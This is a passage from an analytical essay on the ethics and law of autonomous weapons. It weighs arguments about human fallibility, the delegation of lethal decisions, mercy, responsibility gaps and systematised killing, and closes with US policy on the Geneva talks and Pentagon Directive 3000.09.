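The submarine examples are the weaker ones because almost anything that sounds like a Soviet submarine is one, so the officer who laid the mine had in effect judged every target it would encounter. An officer who sends a weapon to search a valley full of villages for armed men has judged far fewer of its possible targets. But this is a difference of degree, and the officer can reduce it by limiting the weapon to a smaller area and fewer hours.

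A soldier firing into a wood can stop if he hears a child scream. A fair test of soldiers against machines would already count this advantage, because soldiers who stop in time kill fewer civilians. If the machine still does better, Schwarz and Renic need another reason for wanting a person to decide at that moment. That reason must be either that the person might spare someone he could lawfully kill, or that his decision is valuable even when it doesn't change the outcome.

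Some critics think that value lies in how killing affects the person who does it. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller quotes, think something is lost when no soldier's mind bears the burden of a death. Heller replies that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and that drone operators have far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. Those rates are weak evidence about the burden, since a person can take a killing very seriously without becoming ill. The people who program or launch an autonomous weapon may also feel the burden.

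Others say that killing is honourable only if the killer risks his own life. Heller points out that this would condemn snipers, bombers and most other modern warfare, and would require armies to waste their soldiers' lives. His reply succeeds, but Schwarz and Renic say that few, if any, opponents of autonomous weapons hold the view he is rebutting.

### Whether a commander can delegate to a machine

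In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates the question of whether a machine could make lethal force decisions well enough from whether it ought to make them at all. He argues that the law of war requires combatants to consider the lives they might take, as well as to distinguish between people they may attack and people they may not. He says commanders may delegate their authority only to another responsible human, whom they must then supervise. They can't delegate it to a machine because a machine is not a responsible agent.

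Asaro illustrates the need for judgement with the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian is taking a direct part in fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause it directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. If soldiers are looting a house and beating the owner's son, and the owner shoots one of them, he causes serious harm directly. But he is defending his son against unlawful violence, so he is not taking a direct part in the fighting, and one has to understand what the soldiers were doing to recognise this.

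This example shows only that the task is hard, and a machine might one day master it. Asaro therefore also compares killing in war with a trial. People have a right to question the rules and to ask whether those rules fit the case, and he thinks only another person can answer them. He would not accept a computer as a judge however well it performed: "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

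The comparison fits poorly on a battlefield. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks has no right to a hearing, and the law allows an attack on him because of his status, whatever he has done. The comparison fits much better when an analyst must decide whether a man on a target list belongs to an armed group. The man may be innocent, and there may be weeks to examine the evidence. Asaro's argument is therefore strongest for the officials and analysts who review attacks, rather than for soldiers under fire, whose decisions best support the fallibility argument.

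Heller replies that his critics never explain why complying with the law always takes human judgement. He thinks ordinary soldiers can follow the law because it relies on visible behaviour, its "machine logic". That is a good answer for uniforms and white flags, but not for proportionality, where he has conceded that choosing the values involves human judgement.

He also answers the objection about delegation. A commander who lays a minefield doesn't pass any authority to the mines, and if an autonomous weapon is also just a tool, the authority stays with the officer who launches it. Asaro is right that the people who wrote the treaties assumed that human beings would do the fighting, but that assumption doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two defenders of the weapons, think the objection rests on a moral principle that one either accepts or doesn't.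 Asaro says the principle is already implicit in the law, but his evidence supports the weaker conclusion that some responsible person must answer for each attack.

If a machine ever became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would use it to advise them. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on his claim that it could do this "just as easily" as it could decide. If the machine alone would wrongly kill two civilians in every hundred attacks, and an officer with its advice would wrongly kill three, Asaro's rule would lead to one more civilian death per hundred attacks. He is committed to accepting that death, because he says human review is a moral requirement even when the automated process is measurably better.

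Asaro sets a demanding standard for the officer, however, who must have training, information and enough time to deliberate, and must answer for what he decides. Asaro warned that someone who approves a stream of targets by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton. He added that an army's ability to degrade human decisions to that level is no reason to lower the standard. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described to journalists would not meet his standard, so they are not evidence against the kind of review he wants.

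### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, bases his objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on the morality of war. Nagel argued that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who shoots an enemy can meet this condition by recognising him as a human being and a combatant, and treating him accordingly. He also respects a civilian's humanity when he grants that she might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to stand in this relation to the person who dies, or to have decided that he should die.

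Sparrow then finds a serious problem with this version of his argument. If the weapon is only a tool, the relation might hold between the victims and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know whom the weapon will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know either, and someone who lays a mine can't know. Sparrow notes that such killing also makes many people uneasy, but the just-war tradition has not decisively rejected it.

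Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on what people think an act expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Customs differ on what counts as mutilation, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is more fundamental than any custom. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill expresses similar contempt, and his evidence is that most people find the idea repugnant.

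He admits that this makes the case against the weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he still thinks it strong enough to justify a ban. One weakness, which he accepts, is that attitudes can change. If people got used to autonomous weapons, as they have to long-range missiles, using one might no longer express contempt. Another is that people may dislike the weapons partly because they expect them to kill the wrong people. To find out how much of the revulsion is about respect, pollsters would have to ask people to assume that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

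Heller unfairly calls Sparrow a "soft" deontologist who would change his mind if machines complied better with the law. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow does say that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong consequentialist case for the weapons, but he says so while setting out Arkin's position, and he then questions whether counting deaths is the right standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow thinks we may expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they are free to comply.

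A soldier's freedom to comply with the law is a good reason to blame him if he murders someone, but it doesn't help a commander choose between a platoon and a machine when he knows that both will sometimes kill the wrong people. Many of the soldiers' errors will also be honest mistakes, neither deliberate nor negligent, and freedom to comply doesn't prevent those.

Other critics look at dignity from the victim's side. Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar, cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more psychological harm when machines target them than when soldiers do. Heller answers that this evidence comes from drones with human pilots, so it can't show that people fear autonomous weapons more than other machines. A person under a falling missile usually can't tell whether a pilot or a program released it. Some people might even prefer the program. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that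 a killer who could take pity but doesn't adds to the anguish of dying.

Heller adds that a more accurate weapon may kill more quickly and cleanly. This is unconvincing, because how a person dies depends mainly on the bullet or missile. According to Sparrow, other defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the victim suffers the same whether the missile comes from a robot, a piloted drone or a helicopter.

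### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that the person or thing that kills must do so for the right reasons. Suppose two soldiers each shoot an enemy sniper. One does it to protect a village, while the other hates the sniper's ethnic group and is glad of an excuse. Both killings are lawful and the result is the same, but most people would think worse of the second soldier. A machine has no reasons of its own, so even if it always shot the right people, it could never kill for the right reasons, as the first soldier does.

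One reply is that the person who launches the weapon supplies the reasons, since he may send it to protect the village. In a later article with Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins themselves questioned whether a weapon could break the relation between the target and the person who deploys it, unless the weapon were a full moral agent. Their point was about relations between people, but much the same could be true of reasons. A machine that can't act from good reasons also can't act from hatred, so an army that replaced both soldiers with machines would lose a bad motive as well as a good one.

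Purves and his colleagues don't treat the objection as absolute. Heller quotes their view that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" it, but a drop from 1,000 to 990 might not. Their objection would therefore raise the standard a weapon has to meet, and someone would have to decide by how much.

### What the absolute objections would cost

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons however well they performed. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, says one could still oppose a technically perfect killer robot that obeyed every rule of war. The lawyer Robin Geiss suggests that the irrationality in every human decision to kill may be necessary for the decision to have any moral substance.

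Heller's main complaint is that these objections would prohibit a weapon even if it saved civilians. He thinks nobody can refute them, because people either accept their premises or don't, but he doubts that many would accept them. MacIntosh expects that most people, given a choice between a bad human being who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would not, would pick the robot. The example is slightly loaded, since it compares the worst kind of soldier with the best kind of machine.

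Schwarz and Renic object to judging war by technical effectiveness alone. They say this favours what can be counted and ignores knowledge that comes from experience. The law developed around human beings and takes their failings into account, so they think it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.

In his reply, Heller asks whether opponents of autonomous weapons reject comparing humans with machines or only expect machines to do worse. If they only expect machines to do worse, evidence could change their minds. If they reject the comparison, they have to explain to the people who would die under human control why keeping that control was worth their deaths. That is hard to do, though an opponent could take a middle position like that of Purves and his colleagues, in which human judgement is worth some lives but not an unlimited number.

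One might try to settle the matter by asking the people in danger. Sparrow discusses a report by the historian Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the civilians must choose between two threats and probably did nothing to cause the war. He is right that their preference can't justify attacking them. But he accepts that it may be rational for them to prefer the machine, and if an attack is coming either way, their preference is a strong reason to use whichever method kills fewer of them.

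Enemy soldiers might choose differently. A weapon that always recognises a lawful target is more dangerous to them than a man who might hesitate.

### The unaware soldier at Anzio

The political philosopher Michael Walzer describes an incident at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German who was so absorbed in the fine spring day that he hadn't noticed he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead, although the law would have let them shoot. Leveringhaus holds that the freedom not to pull the trigger at such a moment is essential to keeping our humanity in war.

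A test based on errors would miss this. Sparing the German would not improve the soldiers' score, because killing him would not have been a mistake. A machine that never broke the law could therefore kill more people than soldiers would.

The British sergeant said they should have killed the man, who would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant and adds that the German may later have shot prisoners or murdered Jews. He also argues that mercy is harmless only while it is rare, because if enough soldiers refuse to fire, their side loses, which is bad if that side is defending itself against aggression.

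The sergeant's worry about the trenches was a good reason to shoot. Heller's speculation about later crimes is a weaker one, because the German might equally have surrendered the following week. The law permits killing combatants at any time, but that doesn't make every such killing worthwhile. Still, the example gives the critics little support. An army could program a weapon to hold fire on lone soldiers who pose no immediate threat, and that rule might save more Germans than relying on British patrols to occasionally feel merciful. Leveringhaus would say that following a rule is not mercy, which is true, but the difference would probably matter little to the soldier who was spared.

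Heller doubts that mercy saves many people. He says nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. The figure in his source is for soldiers who shot at the enemy in the Vietnam War, and many of them will have missed, some perhaps on purpose. Like Marshall's ratio, it also doesn't show why the others held their fire.

### Whether mercy protects civilians

Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Heller replies that compassion can't prevent a killing if the soldier doesn't know his target is a civilian, and he cites estimates that attribute as much as 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification. Compassion is also unlikely to stop someone who is dropping bombs from a great height.

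His main reply is that people who feel pity also feel anger and fear, and that these do more harm than pity does good. As evidence of how often compassion fails, he cites a monitoring project's list of 20 conflicts, each involving the deliberate killing of more than 1,000 civilians a year. He may well be right, but nobody has measured how often pity prevents killing, because a soldier who holds fire out of pity usually leaves no record.

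The list of massacres also supports his conclusion less than he thinks, because governments and armed groups ordered some of these killings. An organisation that wants civilians dead would not choose a weapon designed not to kill them.

### Refusing an order

Purves and his colleagues argue that a machine that can't make moral judgements can't resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, gives the example of Egypt in 2011, when the army did not fire on the crowds demanding that President Hosni Mubarak resign. A ruler with an army of robots would not have had to worry whether his troops would fire.

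Heller's answer is a weapon with legal rules that no operator or commander can override. It would never carry out an illegal order, whereas soldiers can choose to. He thinks soldiers are far more likely to obey illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians armed forces murder each year.

This works for a state that wants to obey the law and fears that a rogue officer might not, but it doesn't work in Roth's example, where the government itself would be giving the order. Even the two-key permission in Arkin's ethical governor would not help, because a government that owns the weapon can appoint both keyholders. The government could also label the protesters as fighters, so it would not have to change the rule against attacking civilians.

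Autonomous weapons also reduce the number of people who must agree to use force. A ruler who wants to clear a square with soldiers needs hundreds of them to obey, and he may hesitate if he isn't sure they will. With autonomous weapons, he needs only the few people who program and launch them. Each of them can still refuse, but he can find a few willing people much more easily than hundreds.

Egypt in 2011 was not at war, so the law of war did not govern how its army treated protesters. A defender of the fallibility argument could accept autonomous weapons against enemy tanks but forbid them for crowd control. Asaro would say that the same principle has to cover both, and he lists crowd control, border control and guarding prisoners among the tasks it covers. The two uses would also be hard to keep apart in practice, because a government that buys the weapons for a war will still have them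 during a revolt.

### The responsibility gap

Critics also claim that when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. The machine can't be guilty of anything, and neither the officer who launched it nor the engineers who built it are guilty if they could not have foreseen what it did. Sparrow argued in 2007 that using such weapons would be unethical unless somebody could be held responsible for their decisions. He has since acknowledged that this argument is controversial and probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some of the weapons now in development will have.

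Heller begins with the cases where he sees no gap in accountability. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as if he had used a rifle, and the weapon's records may help convict him. An officer who keeps using a weapon after an unexpected unlawful attack can hardly claim he had no warning.

Heller also rejects the claim that responsibility disappears because so many people design, test, approve and launch the weapon, since only one of them has to be guilty. Suppose a weapon kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for army uniforms. The officer who launched it didn't know about the fault, but the programmer had found it in testing. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

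That conviction would be harder to obtain than he suggests. Aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else commits one, and in this example the officer has not. The programmer may also have known only that such a mistake was possible. Heller notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for this kind of responsibility. Customary international law, which is based on what states do and accept as binding, sometimes requires only awareness of a risk.

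Heller agrees that there is a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the error, but he denies that it is special to machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Neither is a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he believes they are Taliban fighters, or a bomber crew whose bombs the wind carries into a town. Commanders are in the same position whether a human or a machine makes the error, since the law holds them responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and an honest mistake is not a crime.

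Heller thinks a court could usually still convict the commander if a crime has occurred but nobody can identify which member of a large team was guilty. He cites the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in the case of Naser Orić that prosecutors need not name the individual perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

Heller therefore thinks the right question is whether machines would make such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do. That question is incomplete, as an example with invented numbers shows.

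| | Soldiers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians wrongly killed | 100 | 40 |
| Deaths for which a court could convict someone | 20 | 0 |
| Deaths for which it could convict nobody | 80 | 40 |

The gap has halved by Heller's measure, but the share of deaths for which nobody is guilty has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, so every family would now hear that the death was an accident. If the purpose of punishment is to prevent killings, as Heller assumes, the smaller gap matters more than the higher share. Someone who thinks the families are owed justice for its own sake could reply that 20 families would have received it under the old arrangement. But they would have received it only because soldiers had murdered their relatives.

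Heller considers only war crimes, but armies can also respond to a mistake by disciplining a careless soldier, taking away his command or making him explain himself. These measures don't work on a machine, though an army can apply them to the people who approved it. Asaro argues that deliberately designing a system without a responsible person in it is itself unethical. In the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, Bo disputes that targeting mistakes must always leave a responsibility gap.

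States could narrow the gap in criminal responsibility by making it an offence to certify a weapon carelessly. This would fit Heller's proposal to certify weapons, because the people who approve a weapon have less excuse than soldiers for mistakes. Prosecutors would still have to show that one of them had been careless, perhaps years after a committee had jointly signed the approval.

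## The history of dispassionate killing and the criticism of how humans are described

The fallibility argument treats a soldier's fear and anger as dangers that a machine would remove. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz agree that soldiers driven by rage, fear and hatred have murdered innocent people for as long as there have been wars. But they think this picture of humanity is too narrow, because much of the worst killing in history was calm and organised. An official who draws up a list of people to kill may be well rested and bear them no ill will. Taking emotion out of war would not stop him, and Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate this kind of killing than to prevent it.

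They object to what they call intensified systematisation, in which calculating, classifying and killing efficiently take priority over everything else. They say it devalues the people targeted and erodes the moral agency of the people who do the killing. They don't object to all organisation. Armies have always worked through systems, and the law of war is itself a set of standard rules that apply whatever a soldier feels.

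### How a category replaces a person

A system has to sort people before it can process them, and after that their individual circumstances may no longer count. In the Second Boer War, British forces in South Africa fought guerrillas by sweeping the countryside. Renic and Schwarz quote a description of these sweeps as organised "like a sporting shoot", with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The army cleared the land of everything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children, and a woman could not save her home by saying she had never helped a guerrilla.

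Their example from Vietnam is closer to modern targeting. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary and a former Ford executive, tried to manage the war using statistics, above all the body count. Troops were under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and the definition of a suspect was broad. The historian Nick Turse writes that anyone in a conical hat or the loose clothes Americans called "black pajamas" was a potential adversary. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said the system led to "a real incentivizing of death".

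The Vietnam case shows how a quota set by officials can change how soldiers treat villagers. If a farmer and a guerrilla dress alike, killing either one adds to the count. The soldiers were also often frightened and angry, so the quota and their emotions probably both contributed to the killing. If McNamara had replaced the soldiers with machines, fear would no longer have been a factor, but the quota would have remained.

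Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to continue this pattern. The software would combine images, movements and other data, estimate how likely someone is to be a threat, and attack if the estimate passed a threshold. The person couldn't know which data had counted against him, or correct them. A man in a sniper's sights can't explain himself either, but the sniper may notice something the category left out, such as a child holding the man's hand.

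### How procedure weakens conscience

Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing. In 1973, Kelman described three processes that weaken people's usual inhibitions against violence.

- **Authorisation.** A superior orders or quietly approves the violence, and his subordinates stop regarding the decision as theirs.
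- **Routinisation.** The organisation divides the work into small, repeated tasks, so there are few moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right.
- **Dehumanisation.** The killers stop seeing the victims as people. They also lose some of their own humanity, because they no longer act on their own values.

Kelman accepted that hatred plays a substantial part, but he didn't think it was the main cause of violence on a large scale.

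The American drone programme is the most recent example in *Crimes of Dispassion*. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. The journalist Ryan Devereaux concluded that the United States was spending tremendous resources to kill "a never-ending stream of nobodies". An intelligence source told reporters that analysts eventually stopped using a target's name and saw him as just a "selector". Barack Obama said after leaving office that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

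Obama's remark is good evidence because he had reason to defend the programme. But he also said he had imposed substantial reforms to remind everyone that this wasn't target practice, so people inside such a system can notice the slide and act against it.

Renic and Schwarz add in a footnote that the dehumanisation was mainly at the policy level. Many accounts of drone use describe the strikes as intimate and psychologically stressful. This is a problem for the strong version of the fallibility argument, which removes the decision from the people who watch the target and leaves it with the people who set policy. If Renic and Schwarz are right, the policymakers were the ones whose conscience had weakened most.

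They expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three of Kelman's processes. An operator who thinks the machine knows better may defer to it as he would to a superior, a form of automation bias, and he may have only seconds to object. They also value doubt about a target, because it slows an attack and gives a person reason to stop and think. The experiment in which people gave up right answers in favor of a robot's guesses supports the point about deference, but it lasted less than a day, so it can't show whether months of such work would make people care less about whom they kill.

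### What defenders can reply

The most extreme case in *Crimes of Dispassion* is the Nazi camps, where the SS sewed coloured triangles on prisoners' uniforms to mark them as Jews, political prisoners, homosexuals and so on. Renic and Schwarz say that they don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and that they see only an "echo" of the past in them. They need this caveat because sorting people doesn't by itself lead to murder. Medics at a train crash, for example, also label people by colour to decide whom to treat first.

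Defenders can also point out that people ordered and carried out all these killings. Large numbers of soldiers, guards and clerks had a chance to refuse, and the killing went on. If calm people will organise mass murder and others will carry it out, then requiring a human to decide when to fire is a weak protection. Renic and Schwarz admit that people are not a foolproof safeguard, but they still prefer people, who can recognise when to stop even if they often don't, to a machine that can't. That ability protects civilians only if people use it often enough, and in most of the cases in their article too few did.

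Another reply is Heller's proposal for weapons with legal rules that no commander can override. If such a weapon had been used in Vietnam with a rule to fire only at people carrying weapons, and had recognised weapons reliably, it would have spared an unarmed farmer in black pajamas. There would also have been no incentive for it to add him to the body count. It could have recorded every attack, whereas the Americans never fully counted the innocent dead.

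But the people who set the body count would also have decided what the software treated as an enemy. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020) quotes a report by Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, who wrote that robots would not make civilians suffer intentionally "unless specifically programmed to do so". That exception covers the cases that Renic and Schwarz worry about most, in which the policy itself is the crime.

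A third reply is that Renic and Schwarz argue by analogy from selected cases in which systematic violence went badly wrong. They didn't count the operations in which lists and procedures held soldiers back, as a list of hospitals that pilots must not bomb does. To show that more systematic killing leads to more wrongful deaths, they would have to compare campaigns that differed in how systematic they were but were otherwise alike. The Boer War, Vietnam and the Nazi camps differed in almost everything, including whether the governments intended to exterminate anyone.

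A little algebra shows which numbers are missing. Let s be the share of wrongful killings that come from soldiers' fear, anger and fatigue, and suppose the rest come from policy. Suppose also that autonomous weapons would prevent all the killings in the first group and make no mistakes of their own, but would multiply the killings in the second group by k, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse. The total then falls only if

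k(1 − s) < 1, or k < 1/(1 − s)

If three-quarters of wrongful killings come from soldiers' weaknesses, killings that result from policy would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit of removing human judgement. If only a fifth do, an increase of a quarter would be enough. *Crimes of Dispassion* gives no estimate of either number. The two categories also overlap, since in Vietnam a policy and the soldiers' emotions could both contribute to the same death.

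These historical cases show that calm people can commit atrocities, so a weapon's lack of emotion doesn't guarantee lawful conduct. They don't establish that calmness causes atrocities, because the officials who organised the killing also had ambitions and beliefs that a machine doesn't have, and those may have mattered more than their lack of anger.

An army can also learn from historical cases what to watch for. In Vietnam and in the drone programme, the definition of a target was loose or became looser. In Vietnam, commanders also rewarded high body counts, and nobody properly counted the innocent dead. An inspector could check for each of these problems today, whether soldiers or autonomous weapons were doing the killing.

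### People described as faulty machines

Heller accuses his critics of treating machines like people. In their reply to him, Schwarz and Renic also criticise how he describes soldiers, saying he "pathologizes the human agent in war as not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". Heller lists many biases and then discusses "debiasing", noting that training in statistical reasoning has not been fully tested in complex environments. Schwarz and Renic remark that a reader might briefly wonder whether he is discussing a person or a robot, and they accuse him of treating people like machines.

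Heller says critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Schwarz and Renic also object, borrowing his phrase, that he compares real soldiers with an idealised machine.

The word "irredeemably" goes too far, because Heller's certification proposal depends on people judging targets and weapons well when they have time to think. His pessimism is limited to people under fire. He may be too pessimistic even about soldiers, since an American brigade in Iraq reported less misconduct after ethics training. Better evidence could settle whether he is.

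Not all his standards come from machines, either. A commander who forgets how few of the people in a market are fighters will get unarmed people killed, which would be a serious fault even if nobody had ever built a computer.

The criticism is more convincing about what Heller's list leaves out. Psychologists design many of their experiments to produce errors, so a review of them will contain plenty of errors and few examples of people judging well. A list of biases would not include the officer on the USS Vincennes who said the plane might be commercial, or the captain of the USS Sides, who thought it was no threat.

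Heller says he wants to compare counts of civilians wrongly attacked, which would include the effects of good judgement as well as bad. He is wrong to rely on the list of biases when those figures are missing.

### Removing the human to make war humane

The lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos thinks the fallibility argument is part of a much older way of thinking about weapons. He calls it double elevation, because technology is supposed to raise an army above both its enemy and its own human failings. Kalpouzos writes that people who hope for the second elevation see "humanity as the cause of inhumanity" and removing the human as the best chance of making war humane.

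His example of elevation above the enemy comes from Winston Churchill's book about the British reconquest of Sudan. Churchill described infantry firing "steadily and solidly" at Sudanese fighters until "the mere physical act became tedious". These soldiers were neither terrified nor furious, and some were apparently bored. The passage shows that people can calmly kill large numbers of others, but not that these killings were unlawful, since the men they shot were enemy fighters.

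In 1969, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted an automated battlefield within ten years and said Americans would welcome replacing "wherever possible the man with the machine". In Operation Igloo White, American forces hid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat, engine noise and the smell of urine. Computers passed the results to aircraft as targets. Kalpouzos calls the operation a complete failure.

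Westmoreland's forecast is only a weak reason to be careful with Heller's confidence that technology will improve enough. Sensors and software are far better than they were in 1969, and the American military now uses Maven for some of what Westmoreland predicted.

Kalpouzos doesn't think keeping a person in the loop solves the problem. As people come to rely on software for what they know about a target, their judgement becomes more mechanical, even if they still press the button. He wants lawyers to do more than ask whether a weapon is compatible with a set of rules, and to defend an idea of law that includes emotion, imagination and judgement of the particular situation, none of which engineers can turn into code.

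Kalpouzos's account closely fits Gordon Johnson's praise of robots that don't get hungry or afraid. It fits Heller less well, because Heller wants people to write the rules and approve the weapons. Tracing a belief to colonial wars and failed projects also doesn't show that it is false. Kalpouzos himself writes that drone operators have made mistakes, acted recklessly and targeted with prejudice. If a machine did these things less often, his history would not be a reason to prefer the operators.

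### Wiener's cogs and Anders's shame

The mathematician Norbert Wiener helped create the way of thinking that Kalpouzos criticises. During the Second World War, he tried to predict the paths of German aircraft by treating each pilot and his plane as a single unit. According to Kalpouzos, nobody managed to turn this work into a weapon, but it led to cybernetics, Wiener's theory of communication and control in animals and machines.

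By 1950, Wiener was warning about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". Renic and Schwarz quote his claim that whatever is used as an element in a machine is an element in the machine, even if it is flesh and blood.

An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds is a good example of what Wiener feared. Critics can cite his case as a reason to slow the process down, but defenders can also cite it as a reason to remove him from the process.

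The German philosopher Günther Anders had a similar fear. In 1959, he began writing to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt about his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders told him that people can now be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they can't imagine, and which they would reject if they could. Eatherly's case shows that a conscience can survive such use, but his guilt came too late to help anyone in Hiroshima.

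Anders's idea of Promethean shame is the closest match for the charge that Heller measures people by machine standards. It is the shame people feel in front of their own machines because they were born and not made, and it is named after Prometheus, who made people out of clay in Greek myth. A person who feels it despises himself "in the same way that things would despise him if they could", as Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) translates Anders.

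In Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, Schwarz argues that people come to judge themselves by a machine's speed, precision and capacity for improvement, and conclude that they are the weakest link. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* adds that people wish they could be repaired or replaced like machine parts.

This fits some of the arguments for autonomous weapons well, particularly those about speed. In 2021, General John Murray asked an audience at a military academy whether a human could pick out which robots in a swarm to attack and make 100 individual decisions, and whether a human even needed to be in the loop. People fail this test only because engineers have built swarms that are too fast for them. An army may still have to defend itself against such a swarm, but that doesn't make speed a good standard for deciding whether to shoot a man on a roof.

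Anders's idea of shame before machines fits Arkin's and Heller's main concern badly. They object to soldiers killing prisoners and children, which people condemned long before there were computers. Both also admit that machines can't yet do the job, so they can hardly be ashamed that machines do it better. Even if Anders were right about their motives, that would not show that they are wrong about how many civilians the weapons could save.

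*Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* notes that Anders also exaggerated on purpose. *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats his story that the United States took strategic decisions in the Korean War away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain". If true, this would be a very early case of replacing fallible human judgement. But President Truman dismissed MacArthur after he publicly opposed Truman's policy, so the story is better read as a parable than as history.

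Anders's other main idea is the Promethean gap, which Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* describes as the difference "between our action and our imagination". People can build a bomb that kills a city, but they can't imagine that many deaths, so they don't feel responsible for them.

A board that certifies an autonomous weapon would face a smaller version of this gap, because its members would be approving thousands of attacks on people they would never see. Heller counts their distance from the battle as an advantage, but Anders gives a reason to expect it to make the deaths less real to them as well. Schwarz stresses that Anders didn't regard the gap as fate and held people responsible for going along with it. A board could start by watching recordings of the weapon's mistakes before approving it for another mission.

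## Government policy, treaty talks and public opinion

Governments that use the fallibility argument rarely call for removing human judgement from decisions to use lethal force. The United States and Russia have told other states that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and both have opposed negotiating a treaty to restrict them. But both also say that people will control the weapons or exercise judgement over their use.

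### The American case for humanitarian benefits

In 2018, the United States submitted a working paper to the Geneva talks that described five humanitarian benefits of technology related to autonomous weapons. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves if they failed to find a target. Commanders could learn more about where civilians were and estimate the effects of an attack more accurately. Weapons could identify, select and hit targets more precisely, and soldiers would less often have to return fire immediately to defend themselves.

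The last benefit resembles Arkin's best argument, that a robot can wait before firing. But only the fourth benefit involves a machine choosing whom or what to attack. Shells that disarm themselves and better maps of nearby villages protect civilians just as well when a person decides to fire. Most of the paper therefore supports the weaker conclusions, in which machines inform or restrain people.

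The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons in 2021. Its vice-chairman, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, said of the idea that the weapons would reduce deaths, "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis." Owen quotes the remark and disagrees with it in *The terrifying development of AI warfare*.

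The duty Work describes is to pursue a hypothesis, which means finding out whether it is true, not deploying the weapons. Finding out would require a comparison of soldiers and machines, which nobody seems to have published.

The commission also argued for building autonomous weapons because America's rivals were already deploying them without ethical rules for their design or use. That argument would apply even if the weapons killed more civilians than human soldiers do. A government that cites both competition with rivals and saving civilians should say which would take priority if a test went badly.

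Owen, a former intelligence officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, understands why people want to remove human bias and emotion from war. But he retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan, Scharre's team saw a young girl circling their position with a herd of goats and realised she was radioing their location to the Taliban. The rules of engagement allowed Scharre to shoot her, but he thought it would be wrong and didn't. He believes an autonomous weapon would probably have fired. As with the German soldier at Anzio, killing her would not count against the machine in a test that counted only unlawful killings.

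Governments' spending should show whether they take the humanitarian benefits seriously. Conroy told the Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the law better than people do, but she saw little investment or interest in the controls this would need. The difficult and expensive measures she listed include a detailed picture of the civilians in an area, updated as they move, and tests of an attack's wider effects on their society, but an army can buy software that finds tanks without buying either of these.

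### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show in realistic tests that a weapon works as intended, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Just Security argued in 2026 that the directive's definitions don't need an overhaul, which suggests the Pentagon had not replaced them by then.

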